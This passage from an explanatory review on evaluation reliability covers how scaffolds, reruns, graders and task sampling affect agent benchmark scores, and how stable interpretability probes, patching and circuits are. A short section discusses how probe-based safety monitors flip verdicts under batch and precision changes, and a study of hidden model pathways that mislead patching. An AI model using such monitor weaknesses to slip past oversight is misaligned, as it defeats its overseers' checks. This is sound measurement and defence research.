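The largest difference between scaffolds was 0.267, or four tasks, for GPT-4o. The team then repeated one combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling scaffold, without changing anything. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks. The rerun therefore changed the score half as much as the largest scaffold effect, and more than several smaller ones.

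None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. React was the worst scaffold for all three models, which is somewhat better evidence of a real difference. If the four scaffolds were equally good and the models' results were independent, the chance that the same scaffold would come last for all three would be 4 × (1/4)³, or about 6%.

The ranking of the models is even less certain. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in the act scaffold and came last in react, but different results on one or two tasks would be enough to change most of these positions.

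### Can a leaderboard rank models reliably?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined this with far more data in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Their main dataset contains 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking reflects only differences that would persist under new conditions.

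Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (particular pairs of model and scaffold) and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone, based on the same data. If a model does well in only one scaffold, a ranking of systems should include that advantage, but in a ranking of models it is an error.

For models, the reliability of a benchmark with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds is

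R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t · s)].

V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models. The next two variances measure how much a model's relative performance depends on the task and on the scaffold. Adding tasks reduces every error term except the one for scaffolds. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, reliability can't exceed

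V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s].

If these two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, the limit is 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. In Hardy and colleagues' data, adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The evidence that scaffolds matter more on some benchmarks than on others is stronger than the evidence for how much they matter on any one benchmark.

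### Fix one scaffold, or test the whole system?

Leaderboards often list scores from different scaffolds together. *TerminalWorld* (2026) lists official Terminal-Bench scores of 68.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first score comes from the Terminus-2 scaffold and the second from DeepSeek's own agent, so the 0.6-point gap does not show which model is better.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that comparisons between LLM agents are invalid unless the harness is public. They accept comparisons that either use the same harness for every model or test every model in several harnesses and report how much each factor contributes. They point to SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that harness to Claude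 Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

They also make the stronger claim that on long tasks the harness often matters at least as much as the choice between models of similar ability. The evidence is mixed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model explained nine times as much of the variance as the scaffold did. The result probably depends on which scaffolds a study includes, since three general-purpose scaffolds may be much more alike than a standard scaffold and a developer's own product.

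Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fairer, but the harness may still suit some models better than others. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first with 93.6% when the harness included a reviewer, and last with 82.1% when the model had to find the rules through a search tool. Models with adjacent ranks had overlapping confidence intervals, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

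A shared scaffold can entirely hide the differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues describe this problem in their benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads and cleans trade records. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results automatically. With this scaffold, seven models' submissions on one task were byte-identical. When the models had to do this work themselves, their scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 1.

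The alternative is to treat the model and scaffold together as the system under test. OpenAI argued for this in a July 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) kept the reasoning and summarized old context when it became too long. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, replied that its official scores use no provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair.

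In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7% with a harness whose minimal interface is the same for all providers, and 99.9% with one that uses the provider's own context management. ARC Prize now has both harnesses and reports their results separately because it considers them answers to different questions.

Someone choosing a product needs the score and cost of the complete system, since they will use the model and scaffold together. To show that one model is better than another, researchers need to test both with the same scaffold, and preferably repeat the comparison with several, because a ranking from one scaffold may not hold with another.

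Both kinds of test require the team to disclose the harness. Li and colleagues propose a card that records the value of every setting, the score, the range of scores under other reasonable settings, and what the team did not vary. They acknowledge that a team could still choose a range of settings that makes its result look stable. For an agent, Vats and Golev would add token use, waiting time and the full specification of the harness. Their study used the provider's default sampling settings. They warn that these defaults can change, so an exact replication would have to fix them too.

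## How far apart are repeated runs when no setting changes?

Two runs of the same agent on the same 500 coding tasks usually score one or two percentage points apart, even at temperature 0. On a smaller benchmark graded by a language model, the best and worst of 23 runs were almost 19 points apart. Averaging several runs reduces this spread, and the number of runs a team needs depends mainly on how small a difference it wants to detect.

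### Ten runs of every configuration

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at the model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They repeated each of the 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table shows the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation of the ten scores in brackets.

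| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 23.9% (1.4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% (1.2) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 34.4% (1.5) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% (1.0) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 34.9% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% (1.6) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Within each configuration, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A single run of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1.0 could have scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4%.

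Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points, none lower than at the recommended temperature. Some were higher, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) only delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median rose from 9 to 32. These positions are usually within the first few percent of a trajectory, the full record of the model's text and the tools' output. Rounding can cause the first difference, and an agent's tools may add others, for example through differences in timing. A different token can lead to a different command, whose output becomes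 part of the model's next input.

In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

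### When the grader varies too

LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks in which agents use external tools, has a language model grade each attempt, whereas SWE-bench Verified uses fixed tests. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks solved) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

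The grader makes two calls to a language model for each task. In the first call, the model lists the key points that a good attempt should cover, and in the second, it judges the attempt against that list. The grader uses the human-written steps for each task only if the first call fails. Two identical attempts can therefore be judged against different criteria in different runs, and the model can also judge a borderline attempt differently each time.

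The grader must account for some of the spread, but complete reruns don't show how much, because the agent's behavior also changed. Separating the two would require grading the same saved attempts repeatedly, first with a fixed list of key points and then with a new list each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe this test but did not run it.

A grading model isn't always the main source of variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, combines formal checks with scores from a model. Five runs of GLM-5.1 had a standard deviation of 0.94 on its 100-point index, and the formal checks of the agent's final result contributed 60.5% of the variance. Of 32 test items, 15 passed these checks in every run, one failed in every run, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

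### Calculating the spread from single tasks

Tasks with a changing result produce all of the spread. If a system solves a task with probability *p*, one attempt adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of solved tasks. This is zero for a task that the system always or never solves, and at most 0.25, for a task that it solves half the time. As Wang (2025) shows in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, if the results on different tasks are independent, the score on a fixed set of *N* tasks has the variance

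V = Σ p(1 − p) / N².

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks in a 500-task benchmark, always solves another 150 and never solves the remaining 150. Only the first 200 tasks add variance, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each, for a total of 50. The variance of the fraction solved is therefore 50/500² = 0.0002, and the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, close to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

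The formula also limits the standard deviation to at most 2.2 points with 500 tasks. With 95 tasks and an average of 69.4%, as in LiveMCPBench, the limit is 4.7 points, and reaching it would require every task to have the same 69.4% chance of success. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is above this limit, but with 23 runs it has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could explain the excess. The results may also not have been independent, for example because an external service was slow during some runs and several tasks failed together.

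Per-item records give a much better estimate of the spread than totals do. If a task passes in *c* of *K* runs, a team can estimate its *p*(1 − *p*) as

(c/K) · (1 − c/K) · K/(K − 1)

and add up the results. Wang gives the example of 100 tasks, each solved half the time, and five runs. The variance estimated from the five totals is itself so uncertain that its own variance is about 500 times that of the estimate from the individual results. But the better estimate relies on independence, so it would miss a problem that affects many tasks at once.

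### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose two systems' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs, and one system is truly 2 points better on these tasks. If each runs once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.4, or 2.0 points, so the worse system would score higher about 16% of the time.

A common target is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a test has an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, and only a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. For a difference Δ and a standard deviation σ, Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs per system as

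n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With the unrounded σ of 1.414 points and a Δ of 2 points, *n* is 7.8, so each system needs eight runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number, to 32.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two systems takes 9 runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36, if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the median in their data. So a paper that reports an improvement from 31% to 33% after one run of each system gives little evidence that the higher-scoring system is better.

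### These tasks, or tasks like them?

As with the 200 word problems at the start, a score varies more across fresh samples of tasks than across reruns of the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a single-run score on a fresh sample into two parts:

total variance = [variance of p across tasks + average of p(1 − p)] / N.

In the 500-task example, the first part of the variance is 0.15/500 and the second is 0.10/500. These give standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.4 points, which combine to 2.2. Averaging eight runs lowers the second standard deviation to 0.5 points but leaves the first unchanged, so the total only falls to 1.8, and reducing it much further requires more tasks.

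Wang criticizes papers that use the variation between reruns as their only error bar, and names the Terminal-Bench paper as an example. Such an error bar is correct for a claim about the exact tasks tested, but usually too narrow for a claim about general ability.

The choice of tasks affects a comparison between two systems less if both attempt the same ones, because a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A team can take advantage of this by computing the difference in scores task by task. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when each is run once and the results are unpaired. Pairing the results lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

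Wang also compared, on SWE-bench Verified, two training runs that started from the same model. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from a single attempt at each task. For systems this closely related, eight runs would be nearly enough even for the broader claim. Unrelated systems may differ more in which tasks are hard for them.

### Pass@k and pass^k

An average score does not show whether a system solves the same half of the tasks every time or each task half the time. Two other measures do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a system has made *m* attempts at a task and *c* succeeded, the estimates are

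pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

averaged over all tasks. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task that succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%, and pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%. With *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

The system in the 500-task example has a pass@1 of 50%, a pass@5 of 69% and a pass^5 of 31%. A system that had a 50% chance of solving each task on every run would have the same pass@1, but a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

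The first two rows of the next table are Bjarnason and colleagues' results at the recommended temperatures. The third is from Li, Ko and colleagues' *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), in which agents attempted 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, 20 times each.

| System | k | pass@k | pass@1 | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
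| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 89.4% | 51.7% | 10.9% |

On the business tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% on average and Kimi-K3 solved 57.4%. The gap was wider for tasks solved in all 20 attempts (pass^20), at 47.5% for Opus and 17.6% for Kimi. If every task had been equally hard for Opus, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them in all 20 attempts (0.665²⁰). Its successes must therefore be concentrated on tasks that it solves almost every time.

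Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a test suite that the agent's code must pass. Pass^k is more informative for tasks such as sending a customer's refund, where a failed attempt does harm even if other attempts would have worked. A report of either measure has to state *k*, because pass@k can only rise with more attempts and pass^k can only fall. The τ-bench paper introduced pass^k in 2024. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts.

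### Why not fix the seed?

Even if a fixed seed makes a sampled run repeatable, the score is only one draw from the range of possible scores. In the 500-task example, seed 42 might give 51.5% every time and seed 43 might give 48.5%. A team that used only seed 42 would see no variation and could not tell that its score was 1.5 points above the average.

Sharing a seed doesn't make a comparison between two systems much more reliable either. Wang calls fixed seeds brittle because they work only for the exact same model. After a change to the model or the prompt, the same random numbers are applied to different probabilities and soon select different tokens. The difference between the two scores can then vary about as much as it would with unrelated seeds.

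Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With one sampled answer per question at temperature 1, the total variance per question is 1/4. Averaging many answers per question can reduce it to 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its answer to each question is always right or always wrong. The variance is again 1/4, but averaging repeated answers can't reduce it.

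Lowering the temperature can also change the average, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' AIME'24 test. In nano-agent, temperature 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's average by 11 points without making its scores steadier.

### Spending a fixed budget

Eight runs of two systems on 500 tasks require 8,000 attempts, which many teams can't afford. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for 80 runs of the two models they hosted themselves. At that rate of about 44 GPU-hours per run, eight runs of one such system would take about 350 GPU-hours.

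Larger differences need fewer runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs per system are enough to detect a 5-point difference, and one is enough to detect 10 points. A team that can do only two runs can still report a 1-point difference, as long as it says the result is inconclusive. Some tests don't need repeats. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the sampling noise.

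If more tasks are available, adding them is usually better than repeating the existing ones. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, answering every question twice reduces the total variance by a third, while using twice as many questions would halve it. Answering each question four times also halves it, but requires twice as many answers as doubling the number of questions. No number of repeats can reduce the variance by more than two-thirds.

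When the set of tasks is fixed, a team can run every task once and repeat only some. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested this with recorded results from 880 LiveCodeBench tasks. They estimated the average of five planned runs per task, 4,400 in total, using one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks chosen at random. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the unseen runs probably agree too, which justifies a narrower confidence interval. Compared with drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, this method gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The guarantee covers the planned runs on those 880 tasks, and it requires choosing the 220 before seeing any results.

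Running fewer tasks to make room for repeats is riskier. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used published results to find what share of a benchmark's tasks is enough to tell which of two systems scores higher on the full benchmark. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong decisions in either direction and at most 25% undecided comparisons. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks and τ-bench needed 25%, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough.

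The team doesn't know in advance which tasks are unstable, so it can't repeat only those. Even two runs may not reveal them, because a task with a 50% success rate gives the same result twice in a row half the time. If the team did know, it could skip repeats of the stable tasks, which add nothing to the variance. In the 500-task example, one full run and seven more runs of the 200 unstable tasks would take 1,900 attempts instead of 4,000. Repeating only the failures would be worse, because counting any later success as a pass can only raise the score, moving it from pass@1 toward pass@k.

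Choosing tasks by their earlier results works better when the goal is to find failures. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji (2026) tried this on recorded runs of 70 τ-bench airline scenarios, giving more weight to failures with serious consequences. With 50 attempts, the method found 86% of the weighted failures that a perfect choice of attempts could have found, compared with 25% when the attempts were spread evenly. The failure rate in such a sample is too high to use as a benchmark score, because the method by design returns to scenarios that fail.

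A team with a single job may not need to rank coding agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. But a team could get a better program from three attempts by rejecting any that broke the task's data rules and keeping the one that did best on a separate evaluation set.

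## Do interpretability results survive a rerun?

Some interpretability results survive a rerun, but others change a great deal. Classifiers that read a model's activations at the end of the prompt give nearly the same outputs when the batch size or number format changes. Classifiers that read activations at generated tokens are less repeatable, mainly because the model generates different text. Results vary the most when researchers try to find the parts of a model that carry out a task, and rounding is usually not the main reason.

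Researchers may call a result unstable because it changes with rounding, with the random choice of prompts, or with another analyst's reasonable settings. Running in fp32 on the same hardware reduces rounding differences, and using more prompts reduces the effect of which ones a seed picks. Neither helps if two analysts get different answers because they chose different settings.

### Probes under nine configurations

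The simplest kind of probe learns a weight vector *w* and a constant *b*. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

s = w · x + b.

The verdict is yes if *s* is positive and no otherwise. If rounding changes the activation by a small amount *d*, the verdict flips only if *s* and *s* + *w* · *d* have opposite signs, so rounding doesn't change the verdict for examples far from the boundary.

Khatri tested how often this happens in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model ran in nine configurations, combining batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 with the number formats fp32, bf16 and fp16. Khatri trained every probe on activations from batch size 4 in one number format, then tested it on activations from the other configurations.

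The plan included 864 probes, covering two tasks, four depths, four token positions and three types of classifier. Khatri discarded 96 of them because Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number fp16 can represent, which left invalid values in 80% of the stored arrays. The other 768 gave usable results.

Khatri counted verdict flips by applying the same probe to the same texts in two runs and comparing the verdicts one by one. The table covers 174 pairs of runs. Its middle columns separate texts whose generated tokens matched at every recorded position from those with at least one difference.

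| Position of the activation | Flips, all texts | Flips, same tokens | Flips, different tokens | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the last prompt token, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. At the 20th generated token, about a fifth of the comparisons involved different text, and those comparisons account for roughly 96% of the changed verdicts. The increase down the fourth column comes partly from how Khatri grouped the texts. Only a third of the texts in that column had diverged by the fifth token, so most of the others were still identical when the probe read them.

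When the models ran in fp32 and only the batch size changed, no verdict flipped in 201,960 evaluations. Those evaluations cover only 1,870 test texts, which Khatri counted once for each combination of model, probe type, token position and pair of batch sizes. The result is good evidence that fp32 was stable in this setup, but weaker evidence about rare flips on other kinds of text.

### Why accuracy misses most of the flips

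As with benchmark scores, gains and losses cancel out in a probe's accuracy. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed from one class to the other and 6,813 changed in the opposite direction. Accuracy changed by 0.31 points on average, but the share of verdicts that flipped was nine times as large.

Chance would produce cancellation on this scale. In a test set of 1,066 film reviews, 2.76% is about 29 flips. If each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the typical net change is about four verdicts, or 0.4 percentage points. The net change grows only with the square root of the number of flips, so in a larger test set the change in accuracy would reflect an even smaller share of them.

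Disagreement between runs on individual messages may not matter to a researcher who wants to know whether a model represents sentiment at all. It does matter if the probe decides which messages a filter blocks, because two runs could block about the same number of messages but not the same ones. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often runs agree on individual verdicts.

### A stable probe with unstable input

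Changing the batch size in bf16 flipped 0.14% of the probe verdicts at the last prompt token. It changed the model's next token for 2.1% of the texts, 15 times as often, even though the verdict and the next token are computed from the same activations.

The disturbance was the same size in both cases, typically about 1% of the length of the activation vector for the two 8-billion-parameter models. A probe separates only two classes, and most examples are far from the boundary, whereas the model chooses among roughly 100,000 or more tokens, and the top two are often almost tied. By the 20th token, the two runs had diverged on 25% of the texts in bf16, 3.6% in fp16 and none in fp32.

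Khatri also found that the probes did not do worse on text that had diverged. Average accuracy on diverged and matching texts differed by less than a quarter of a point at each position, and which was higher varied. Once the text had changed, 12.5% to 15.8% of verdicts flipped, whichever setting had caused the change. The number format mostly determined how many texts diverged.

To repeat such an experiment, a researcher can save the generated text and run it through the model again before applying the probe. This removes the main source of flips because both runs then use the same text. A live monitor has no earlier text to reuse, so its operator has to make decoding independent of the batch or measure the flip rate under real conditions.

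Real monitors may be less stable than these probes. Spam and film reviews are fairly easy to classify, and a batch size of 16 is small for a commercial server. Safety monitors often use strict thresholds on harder texts, so more examples fall near the boundary. Searches for the most similar examples are also more sensitive than the probes. In bf16, changing the batch size replaced some of a text's ten nearest neighbors even at the prompt, where the probes were almost unaffected.

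### When the GPU changes with the format

Khatri ran most of the experiment on an NVIDIA L4, but Llama and Qwen were too large for that card in fp32, so those runs used an A100. For these two models, any comparison between fp32 and a 16-bit format therefore also changes the GPU, and the two effects cannot be separated from these results.

The comparisons between batch sizes do not have this problem, since each used one type of GPU. Gemma-3-4B is small enough that all its runs fit on the L4. In that model, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% from switching between fp32 and bf16. Khatri treats this as evidence about one model only, because the margin is small.

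In fp32, almost all prompt activations of Llama and Qwen were bit-identical across batch sizes, but none of Gemma's were. It remains unclear whether the model or the GPU explains the difference.

The main finding does not depend on the A100 runs. Changes in configuration moved a prompt probe's accuracy by at most 0.47 points when the GPU stayed the same and at most 0.38 points when the GPU changed. The two groups contain different mixtures of number formats, so the lower figure doesn't mean that changing the GPU helps.

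Khatri also retrained and retested all 864 planned probes on the stored activations. All 7,776 accuracy scores were identical, as were the F1 scores, a second measure of classification quality. Probe training was therefore deterministic at a fixed seed, and the differences between configurations must come from the activations. Khatri did not rerun the language models and used the same training seed, so these results can't be used to judge whether a change of 0.47 points is large or small compared with the change from retraining a probe from a different starting point.

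### Replacing activations on another GPU

A probe can show that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, which means replacing the activation and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose a model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he". The researcher replaces the activation at "king" with the activation at "queen" from a matching prompt. If the model now prefers "she", the intervention has succeeded.

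Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces only part of the activation. It uses gradient descent to find a direction *u*, a vector of length 1, that carries the relevant information. If *h* is the original activation and *h′* the one from the other prompt, the new activation is

h + ((h′ − h) · u) u.

A successful intervention can be misleading if it activates part of the network that the model does not use on ordinary prompts. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by adding hidden pathways to four models. The units in these pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally, but some interventions activated them. Turning the units off again showed which successes depended on them.

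They then compared several methods for detecting such false successes using AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen false success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For one configuration of GPT-2 small, the same code was run with the same seed on the original consumer GPU and on an NVIDIA H20. The table shows three of the detection methods.

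| Measure | Original GPU | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC: distance of the new activation from normal ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| AUROC: effect of its unusual part on other prompts | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| AUROC: effect of limiting later neurons to their normal range | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| False successes among all successes | 246 of 1,024 | 66 of 853 |

The method in the second row appeared to work reasonably well in the original run, but on the H20 it was no better than guessing. The three methods ranked in the same order both times, so the claim that limiting later neurons works best of the three is safer than any individual score.

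Liu and Chen attribute the differences to DAS training and to a matrix decomposition that some steps depend on. Small numerical differences can lead gradient descent to a different direction, so the researcher then tests different interventions. This makes the effect much larger than in Khatri's experiment, where the probe stayed fixed. Using fp32 did not prevent the differences, since the GPT-2 runs already used it.

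Some scores were less sensitive. When Liu and Chen tried to identify which of all 1,500 interventions, including the failures, owed most of their effect to the hidden pathway, limiting later neurons gave an AUROC of 1.00 on both GPUs. The large changes appeared among the successful interventions, and the set of successful interventions had also changed.

This was one rerun of one configuration. Separating the effect of the GPU from run-to-run variation would require a repeat on the original card, especially since the gradient calculations in DAS may not be deterministic. Liu and Chen base their conclusions on averages over many configurations. For the three larger models, they also used three seeds, which changed the prompts, the hidden pathways and the starting point of DAS. The averages for limiting later neurons usually changed by a few hundredths, except when the hidden pathway kept every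 neuron within its normal range.

### A random control that gave 36% or 8%

In another common experiment, researchers disable a few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and measure how much worse the model gets. Disabling any set of heads might do some damage, so as a control they also disable the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used this control to study induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains the tokens A B and later another A, the model should predict B. Pythia 1B, an open model, did so in 4.05% of 2,000 artificial sequences. Disabling the 11 heads that Xu had linked to induction reduced the rate to zero.

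In the random control with seed 123, disabling 11 other heads unexpectedly raised accuracy to 36.05%, almost nine times the baseline. Xu then repeated the control with eight more seeds for this model and two others.

| Model | Baseline | Control, original seed | Control, mean of eight more seeds | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
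| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

The seed selects which heads to disable, so each seed is a different experiment. Rounding has little to do with the differences between their results. A rerun with seed 123 would presumably give 36% again, even if that draw is unusual.

A researcher who ran only one seed could also reach opposite conclusions about Pythia 1B, depending on the seed. The 36% result suggests that the other heads suppress induction, while the lowest result, 0.65%, suggests that almost any 11 heads in these layers are necessary for induction. Xu tried several follow-up experiments to explain the increase at seed 123 and found no consistent mechanism.

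Xu considers one seed enough when the control has a small effect in the expected direction, and recommends at least five when the effect is large or surprising. Five seeds would have revealed the problem here, but not given a precise average. The standard deviation between seeds is 8.2 points, so the mean of five controls has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

### Finding a circuit in resampled data

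A circuit is a set of components and connections in a model that researchers identify as carrying out a particular task. One standard task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

To find the circuit, researchers take each connection, or edge, and replace the value it carries with the value from an altered prompt. The edge's importance is

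S = output with the replaced value − output with the original value.

They average this score over many prompts and keep the most important edges. Computing it exactly for every edge takes too long in most models, so common methods estimate it from gradients.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that interpretability results should come with error bars, like any other estimate from a sample. In GPT-2 small, the exact importance of an edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a fast gradient method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. If the two are equal, an average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Whether an edge near the cutoff is included in the circuit can easily depend on which prompts are used.

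The team measured how similar two circuits are with the Jaccard index:

J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit.

Researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original one by bootstrap resampling, which picks prompts at random and allows repeats. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits, averaged over three models and three tasks, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges.

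Generating new prompts of the same type gave a higher average of 0.790. Rewording the prompts gave 0.799, but that average leaves out one of the three tasks, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. Somewhat surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than new data did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives changes in wording even though individual edges depend on the sample.

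Changing the method had a larger effect. On a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings of the same basic method gave circuits with 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet their outputs differed from the full model's in 19% and 20% of cases, so the researchers could not have chosen between them by checking how well each reproduced the model's behavior.

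Some of the other circuits were poor explanations. For indirect object identification in the same model, every method produced a circuit with at most 12 edges, and its answers differed from the full model's at least 69% of the time. Disagreement between such circuits is weak evidence of how stable a good one would be.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its index averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Their own average under resampling is well below this threshold.

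### When the analyst chooses differently

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined the analyst's choices more systematically, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. The motive was legal, because the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a circuit would be poor evidence if a second competent analyst could report a different one.

Mahale tested combinations of seven choices: the search method, the way to disable the rest of the model, the altered prompts, the measure of success, the rule for the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts and the seed. Every option came from published software. One search method crashed in every run because of an error in the software library. The other methods gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit and the rest found none that met the required threshold.

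A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behavior takes place and how many components it involves. If *N* combinations produce a circuit and *n(c)* of them lead to claim *c*, the share of pairs with different claims is

F = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

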